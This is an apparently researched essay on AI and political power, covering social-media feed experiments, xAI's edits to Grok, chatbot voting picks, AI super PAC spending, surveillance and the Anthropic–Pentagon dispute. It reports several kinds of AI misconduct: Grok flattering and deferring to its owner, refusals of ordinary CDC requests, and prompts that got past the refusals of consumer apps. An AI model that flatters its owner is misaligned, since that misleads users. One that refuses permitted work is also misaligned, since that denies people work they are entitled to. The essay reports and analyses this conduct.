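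Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero. The researchers calculate that American opinion has taken about three years to change by that much. Participants' anger and sadness changed while they were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

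How long people spent on X and how often they liked or shared posts did not change significantly. About three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience of the site, even though they had installed the extension themselves. An owner who did the same secretly might therefore lose little business and receive few complaints.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm that X itself was using in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks with either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which simply shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

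- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
- Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

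Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on any of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following them. This could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. If so, a regulator who made an owner remove a biased algorithm would not undo the influence the algorithm had already had.

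People who had chosen the chronological feed were a minority, though, and may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The algorithm also seems to have mainly affected Republicans and independents.

The experiment also doesn't show that Elon Musk, X's owner, tilted the feed on purpose. It took place about a year before he endorsed Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues cite research finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. An algorithm that selects popular posts can favour one side even if nobody intends it to.

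Piccardi's extension affected hostility between the parties within a week, while X's algorithm had no such effect in seven weeks. One likely reason is that the extension selected posts for their hostility, while the algorithm added entertainment as well as politics. An owner who tried to change a particular attitude might therefore have more effect than one who only wanted people to keep scrolling.

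### How xAI changed Grok

There is much better evidence of deliberate changes to a chatbot. Musk's company xAI has repeatedly changed how its chatbot Grok, which X users can question in their posts, answers political questions.

xAI blamed two of the changes on employees acting without permission. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). The company said somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering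 for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts (IT-Online).

Musk was openly involved in other changes. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer to the same question changed to low fertility rates, one of his favourite subjects, according to New England Public Media (2025). In July, after another change to the system prompt, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025).

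The New York Times tested Grok by comparing its answers to 41 political questions over time. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes most of the changes to short instructions, such as one to be "politically incorrect". These instructions took little time or effort to write, but their effects were hard to control. In early July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and the update that followed temporarily interrupted the move to the right, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

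A chatbot may also favour its owner when nobody has told it to. Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI said that questions such as "What do you think?" had led the model to look for a position that matched the company's or Musk's. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that the company added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of xAI or Musk.

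Grok has also flattered Musk absurdly. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* lists answers in which Grok rated him a better role model than Jesus and a better pitcher than the baseball star Randy Johnson. These are examples rather than a test, and hardly anyone would be fooled by them. To test for favoritism properly, researchers would ask a chatbot many pairs of questions that differed only in the name of the person or company. They might ask which of two similar products to buy, or whether a law that would cost the developer money was a good idea. A slight preference in those answers would help an owner more than the flattery, and users would be much less likely to notice it.

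### Advice on how to vote

Chatbots from different companies can give very different political advice. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms and told them to name one candidate per race. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

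These percentages exaggerate how far apart the models are. A model with a slight preference for one party could still choose it nearly every time if forced to choose. Convovo also asked its questions through the interface for software developers. The consumer apps refused to choose, and OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, replied that simple prompts got around the refusals, and that the same leanings could affect answers to more general questions, such as which issues matter most.

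GPT's and Grok's biases probably had different causes. When Parikh switched off web searches for a sample of 30 races, GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, while Grok made no choice in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, Parikh suggested that GPT's preference came from the model itself and Grok's came mainly from its searches and sources. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, so Musk's decisions about X could influence what Grok tells its users.

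Convovo's results don't show that either company wanted these recommendations, and outsiders can't easily find out whether they did. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove, even though xAI had started publishing its prompts the year before.

Convovo measured what the models recommended, not whether anyone took the advice. Only 8% of Americans say they use chatbots for election information, according to a Pew survey cited in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026).

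### From experiments to elections

Participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. In the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long with an unsolicited political chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people often matters more than how persuasive each message is. Their participants were also talking to strangers, so AI may not have the same advantage over friends or other people they trust.

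In a real campaign the other side would argue back, perhaps using the same model, and much of the effect might cancel out. The experiment on X's algorithm is more realistic in this respect, because its participants spent seven weeks reading other news and talking to other people. But it changed only a few thousand feeds, and experiments on individuals can't measure the added effects of an owner changing everyone's feed. People would also hear the new opinions from their friends, and politicians might adjust to what seemed popular.

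Even a small effect could decide a close election. If a chatbot reaches a share *r* of voters in a two-candidate race, and a share *s* of those people switch sides because of it, then:

*change in the margin* = 2 × *r* × *s*

Each voter a chatbot persuades to switch candidates changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. If the chatbot reached 8% of voters and switched the votes of 2% of them, the margin would change by 0.32 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close race. If it reached half of all voters and switched the same share, the margin would change by 2 points, enough to reverse many elections.

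The 2% figure is invented, and the experiments don't provide a real one. An average shift of 1.9 points on an agreement scale could change many votes or almost none, depending on how many people were undecided. So the evidence supports Hadshar's doubt that influence over opinion would be enough on its own to concentrate power. Such influence could still help someone who was already close to winning, and investigators would have trouble proving afterwards that it had, because they couldn't rerun the election with a different chatbot.

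### What people would lose if governments restricted social media

Social media lets people with little money or status reach the public. In May 2020, Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old in Minneapolis, filmed a police officer killing George Floyd and posted the video on Facebook. The police had described the death as a medical incident. Frazier didn't need an editor's permission to contradict them, and her video led to protests around the world.

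Social media also helps people organise. A popular online campaign can show people that they wouldn't be alone in defying a government. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during the mass protests of January 2011, presumably for this reason. The protests continued and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later, so the protesters could manage without social media once they were on the streets, though it might have been much harder for them to start without it.

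Restrictions aimed at powerful owners could hurt the people they are meant to protect. A law requiring chronological feeds would take away an owner's control over ranking, but it would also make it harder for unknown people to reach anyone who doesn't already follow them. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, political activists wrote 27% of the posts chosen by X's algorithm and 22% of those in the chronological feed. For news organisations, the figures were 11% and 27%. Chronological feeds would give established media more attention and activists of both parties less.

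Identity checks would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts with AI, but they could expose dissidents to their governments. A ban on AI in political campaigns would protect voters from large numbers of half-accurate claims, but it would leave persuasion to those who could afford to hire people, such as the professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments, who cost £140 an hour.

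## How much political influence do AI companies have already?

AI companies and their investors pay for advertisements to try to sway voters. They also lobby officials and supply governments with staff, advice and software. The companies have further influence because politicians worry about what would happen to the stock market if they did badly. Campaign spending is the easiest of these kinds of influence to measure, because US law requires political committees to report it.

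### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. According to the tracking project Citation Needed, the network copied the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, partly as a warning to other politicians.

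Public First supports candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic (2026) says the group can't use its donation to influence any candidate's election. The donation can still help campaigns indirectly, because using it for public education lets the group spend more of its other donations on them. Amodei also gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

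Neither network is very open about its money. Public First's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, got about three-quarters of its funds from Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, has complained that Leading the Future's two main committees sent more than 90% of their spending through two Delaware corporations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), this hides which firms made the advertisements.

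Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares these sums with $166 million from Fairshake and more than $445 million from Elon Musk. Musk's money mostly helped Republicans in general, so counting it as AI money would make the industry's campaign look several times larger than it was.

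### New York's 12th district

The most expensive contest for both networks was the Democratic primary in a safe Manhattan seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. Leading the Future made him the only candidate it campaigned against. Press accounts put AI-linked spending on the race above $29 million, and figures drawn largely from filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) agree:

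| Committee | Main backers | Position on Bores | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network | For | $15.03 million |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against | $8.16 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto executive who has invested in Anthropic | For | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | AI workers and people linked to AI safety | For | $2.5 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | A pro-regulation group founded in June 2026 | For | $0.29 million |

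The total is about $29.3 million. The two largest sums come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its page on *Think Big* (2026), both from 1 December. The next two are Transformer's estimates from just after the primary, and the last is the sum of two entries in Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026).

Bores's supporters outspent Think Big by about 2.6 to 1, and he still lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35% with most votes counted. But Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Counting Bloomberg's money, spending was nearly even, with about $21 million for Bores and $18 million for Lasher or against Bores.

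It is hard to tell whether the attack on Bores worked. A prediction market gave him a 10% chance when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Some people think the attacks made him famous. But Lasher's chances also rose, from 61% to 68%, so part of Bores's gain probably came from other candidates falling behind. Jobs and Democracy PAC's support came late. It had spent only $3.9 million by 5 June, 18 days before the primary, according to an FEC *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

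The result did little for the industry's policy aims. Gautam Mukunda pointed out in a Bloomberg column that Lasher had co-sponsored the same safety bill. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

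### The November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races still uncalled when Bloomberg counted. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won.

These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. To illustrate with invented odds, a committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance can expect 40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2 winners even if its money has no effect. By late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

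White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that most of what crypto and AI super PACs spent on competitive races backed losers. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Sherrod Brown, the most famous candidate Fairshake had previously helped defeat, won in Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centres.

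Voters disliked AI, but it's less clear that AI decided how they voted. In an exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That figure probably overstates AI's importance, since people can name any number of major factors, and someone angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on frontier models. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes national conditions so unfavourable to Republicans that Democrats won even in Texas, where Musk had spent about $224 million.

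Even a modest effect on votes could influence politicians a lot, because they have to guess why they won or lost. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money.

### Lobbying, staff and expertise

Companies also deal with officials directly. Meta reported to Congress that it spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI reported $1.76 million. Those figures are old for such a fast-growing industry, but they show how cheap lobbying is compared with elections. Think Big spent more than four times OpenAI's 2024 lobbying budget on defeating one candidate. The figures also leave out the most valuable kind of access, because a chief executive can phone a president at almost no cost. In September 2026 the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI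 with Trump, who encourages the industry to police itself. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also attended the G7 summit in France, and Mukunda thinks the leaders there treated them as equals.

People move between the AI industry and government in both directions. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz, later a main funder of Leading the Future, and became a White House adviser on AI in 2025. The same year, the US Army made senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels. Going the other way, Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024 after leading the National Security Agency, and two former members of Congress run Public First. Officials who have spent their careers among AI investors are more likely to find the investors' assumptions natural than to do a former or future employer a deliberate favour, which these moves don't prove anyone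 did.

Governments hire these people for their knowledge. House Democrats set up a commission on AI in December 2025 and said it would develop expertise "in partnership" with AI companies (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Jobs and Democracy PAC later spent $1.62 million supporting Valerie Foushee, one of the commission's co-chairs, in a close primary. Congress lacks basic facts as well as expertise. Wiblin wants it to make the companies say under oath which models they are training and how much compute they are using. Without that information, legislators can't easily regulate the companies, and a company that chooses what to tell them has some influence over what they consider a problem.

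The new Congress will be somewhat better informed about AI. Its members include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Public First helped elect both.

### Government systems and the stock market

Governments that use AI face switching costs too, even when they spend little on it. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with OpenAI was worth up to $200 million, less than 0.03% of the US defence budget. But once officers plan operations with a particular model, dropping it could be disruptive.

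As a supplier to the Department of Defense, Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, which led to a bitter dispute. The department can turn to Anthropic's competitors, so a single developer's leverage is limited for now. Foreign governments have fewer alternatives. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato observes that the European Union leads the world in digital regulation but relies on outside companies for the infrastructure it is trying to regulate.

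AI companies may also have influence because so much money is invested in their success. In 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of that year. This probably overstates AI's contribution, because the category includes all kinds of software and the US imports much of the equipment, which subtracts from GDP. Still, a politician who expects a new law to cause a crash has reason to hesitate, since a crash would hurt voters' pensions as well as billionaires. Trump sees AI as an engine of the stock market, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

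AI companies might lose that influence in a crash. In October 2026, progressive House members introduced a resolution against bailing them out if the boom ends badly (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

### Did any of this change the law?

A company has influenced a law if legislators would have decided differently without its efforts. Nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise, but the attempts to override state AI laws give some indication.

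In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Many AI companies and investors wanted a measure like this, and Republicans controlled both houses, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. A year later Congress still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

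The 99–1 vote showed that wealthy backers and a sympathetic government weren't enough to win. It isn't evidence about the influence of super PACs, because Leading the Future didn't exist yet. After more than a year and at least $54 million, the network still doesn't have the national framework it wants.

The industry is in a much stronger position to block laws than to pass them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Even if every Democrat voted for a strict AI law, its supporters would need at least four Republican senators to pass it. To override a veto, they would need at least 11, plus up to 40 Republicans in the House. Developers that oppose regulation can therefore block a law with only Trump's veto and the support of 34 senators. But the absence of a federal law doesn't prove that they blocked one, because most bills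 fail in Congress anyway.

Companies can also get a law weakened. Before New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she had its maximum fine cut from $30 million to $3 million. The industry had lobbied against the bill, which may explain the change, although she said she wanted the bill to match California's law.

Campaign money seems to have bought less loyalty than its donors hoped for. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Spending could be more effective as a threat than as a way to win loyalty. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) described super PAC spending as partly a signal to other politicians, and Mukunda argues that an industry doesn't need to win every race if politicians are afraid of it. This argument is hard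 to test because frightened legislators leave no record of the bills they decided not to write. Several AI bills were circulating in Congress within weeks of the election, so at least some legislators were not deterred.

The two networks partly cancelled each other out in New York, where one spent heavily to undo the other's work. But both promote AI, and neither campaigns to stop companies from building more powerful systems, which Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to do. Competition between AI donors can therefore protect people from policies the donors disagree about, but not from policies that suit both.

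### The East India Company and the Gilded Age

Mukunda compares AI companies to the British East India Company, founded in 1600. The company minted coins, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. After winning the right to tax Bengal in 1765, it raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money.

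Its hold on Parliament is the best part of the comparison, since legislators with a stake in a company have to decide whether to restrain it. The rest fits poorly because AI companies have no territory to tax and no troops, and they rely on governments to protect their data centres and enforce their contracts. Mukunda suggests drones may make soldiers unnecessary, but a drone army controlled by a company is still hypothetical.

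Parliament had been restricting the East India Company for decades before the Indian uprising of 1857. Britain then nationalised the company, which Mukunda says broke its power. The company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and needed a government loan, which let Parliament impose conditions the next year. Parliament put the company's political decisions under a government board in 1784, ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. Parliament had most leverage when the company needed money or a new charter. None of this gave Indians a say, and their new ruler was also unaccountable to them when the Crown took over the company's land and army in 1858. This suggests that nationalising AI would not by itself solve the problem of concentrated power.

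The Gilded Age, the period of rapid industrial growth in the late 19th-century United States, is a closer match. Railways and oil companies were enormously wealthy, were hard for customers to avoid and spent freely on politics. Standard Oil gave $250,000 to William McKinley's presidential campaign in 1896. Business was divided then too, and merchants who resented railway prices were among those demanding regulation.

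Reformers needed about 30 years to curb these companies. Congress began regulating railways in 1887 and passed an antitrust law in 1890, but the Supreme Court didn't order the break-up of Standard Oil until 1911. The break-up made John D. Rockefeller richer, because his shares in the successor companies rose in value. Reformers also had the advantage that railways and oil companies couldn't operate without large numbers of workers, who could vote and strike. Their successors might lose that advantage. Reformers also won a ban on corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, but court decisions in 2010 weakened its effect by allowing unlimited donations to committees that spend independently of candidates. Those decisions allow Leading the Future and Public First to operate on this scale.

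## How could AI free governments from the checks on them?

Governments can restrain AI companies, as Parliament eventually restrained the East India Company, but they also stand to gain from the companies' products. Spying on, censoring and punishing citizens takes a lot of labour, and the expense limits how much of it governments can do, even where the law doesn't. AI could remove most of that expense.

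### The cost of watching everyone

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989 and roughly twice as many informants, in a country of 16 million people. Even a force that size couldn't read everything people wrote or listen to everything they said.

A rough calculation shows how AI could reduce the number of people a government needs to read its citizens' messages. If each person sends and receives 5,000 words a day, and a human reads 250 words a minute, one reader could cover 24 people in an eight-hour shift. A country of 340 million would need about 14 million readers. For an AI model, 5,000 words is about 6,700 tokens. At an assumed price of 20 cents per million tokens, reading one person's messages would cost about 49 cents a year. Reading the whole country's would cost $166 million a year, compared with the roughly $100 billion the United States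 spends annually on intelligence.

That figure leaves out the cost of getting the messages, which companies may encrypt and the law may protect. It also doesn't account for the AI's mistakes. If 10,000 people in that country were planning violence and the AI classified 99% of people correctly, it would flag 9,900 plotters and 3.4 million innocent people. Police looking for terrorists would find such a list nearly useless. A ruler who wanted to frighten his opponents might not mind the errors, and he could also use the system to compile a file on anyone he had already decided to ruin.

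AI makes censorship easier in a similar way. Chinese internet users have long avoided keyword filters by replacing a forbidden word with one that sounds like it. A language model can often identify the intended meaning, so this trick should work less well.

Automated detection of rule-breaking could be just as useful to a ruler. Nearly everyone breaks a traffic, tax or licensing rule occasionally and goes unpunished because nobody notices. If software detected every breach, whoever chose which ones to prosecute could punish almost any critic without passing a new law.

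### When nobody is there to refuse

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order, but the resignations showed the public that something was badly wrong. Nixon resigned ten months later.

Software that processed the dismissal would have given no such warning, and Nixon wouldn't have had to justify the order to it.

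An AI system can keep a complete record of its instructions and actions, so a court that could read the record might learn more than it would from human officials, who can lie about what they did and shred the evidence. This helps only if the government has to keep the record and can't decide who sees it. Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, but a government might insist on a version that obeys them.

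### What facial recognition did in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from Chinese police forces. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest leads local authorities to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest.

Researchers collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020. They matched these by prefecture, a unit of local government, with records of almost 3 million government contracts. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with facial-recognition companies. In one, from 2018, a city police department in China's Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the province.

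The researchers compared each prefecture with itself over time, allowing for nationwide changes from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter, and their purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about 0.4.

Some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers isolated unrest they could attribute to the weather. A thunderstorm may affect whether people protest but is unlikely to affect police contracts in any other way. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the algorithm divides the data at random,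 and the median estimate across 100 runs with different random starting points was 0.24.

Testing whether the technology worked was harder. Troubled places buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether it weakened the effect of weather that usually brings people out:

*unrest* = *a* × *AI* + *b* × *weather* + *c* × *weather* × *AI* + other factors

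*AI* is the stock of facial recognition that local security agencies had already bought, and *weather* measures how favourable the weather was to unrest. Both are in standard deviations from the average. The estimates of *b* and *c* were about 0.92 and −0.23. So in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, a rise of one standard deviation in *weather* increased unrest by about 0.92. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the same rise increased unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less.

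Several comparisons suggest that policing was responsible. The estimated effect of AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, was much smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, but cameras and facial recognition together reduced the weather's effect on unrest by more than half.

Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the only direct evidence that governments need fewer people for repression when they have AI, although it covers only new hires.

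The Chinese government's purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of its first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers. Companies with these contracts were also more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues call the possible result an "AI-tocracy", in which the regime pays for innovation that then strengthens the regime. The finding is important because many economists have thought that autocracy discourages innovation.

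The evidence on unrest is weaker than the evidence on purchases. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI wasn't effectively random, so places that bought a lot of it may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. The estimate of *c* is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about −0.45. And *a* was only −0.008, so AI made hardly any difference when the weather was average. It seems to have prevented some outbreaks without making places calmer in general.

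Censorship might distort the news reports, although Beraja and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest. Their main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provinces and the central government. Provincial authorities signed almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, where surveillance is most intense. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

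### After 2020

The study ends before governments could use large language models, but in a later case in China, simpler software let a handful of officials restrict the movements of more than a thousand people without sending police. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in several rural banks planned to protest in the city of Zhengzhou. Many of them found that the Covid app on their phones had turned red, which barred them from public transport and most buildings. An official inquiry concluded that local officials had done this to 1,317 depositors without any medical reason.

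The public was furious, and the government punished five officials. Depositors still protested in Zhengzhou the following month. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions despite the cameras. Police used phone data to trace some of the protesters, but the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance made protest more dangerous but not impossible, and the rulers still seem to have feared protests.

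Democracies use the same technology, but people there have more ways to challenge it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting because facial recognition had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a security video. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. Williams had a lawyer, an independent court and a police force that had to tell him why it had arrested him. Someone who loses a job or a visa because of a secret AI assessment may never learn about the assessment, and so may never be able to challenge it.

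### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the department used its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

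In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. The following January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage their products, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential supplies, to force it to cooperate.

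In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop the two limits and gave different reasons for each. Government agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought this was incompatible with democratic values. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI isn't reliable enough, though he also said it lacks the judgment of professional soldiers. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, so this refusal was not necessarily permanent.

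On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that defence contractors could not do business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon's formal letter of 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

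Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California court temporarily blocked the government's actions later that month. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interference with the military's AI supply during a war.

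The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided its case on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had misused the supply chain law. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which relied heavily on the claim, since backed away from by government lawyers, that Anthropic could get into its models after delivery. Lin also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after calling it a danger to national security. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

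A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to a report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

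The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic can't alter a model it has already delivered but does train the next one. Government lawyers pointed out that a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. The incident shows that a developer's training choices can obstruct government work even when nobody intends sabotage.

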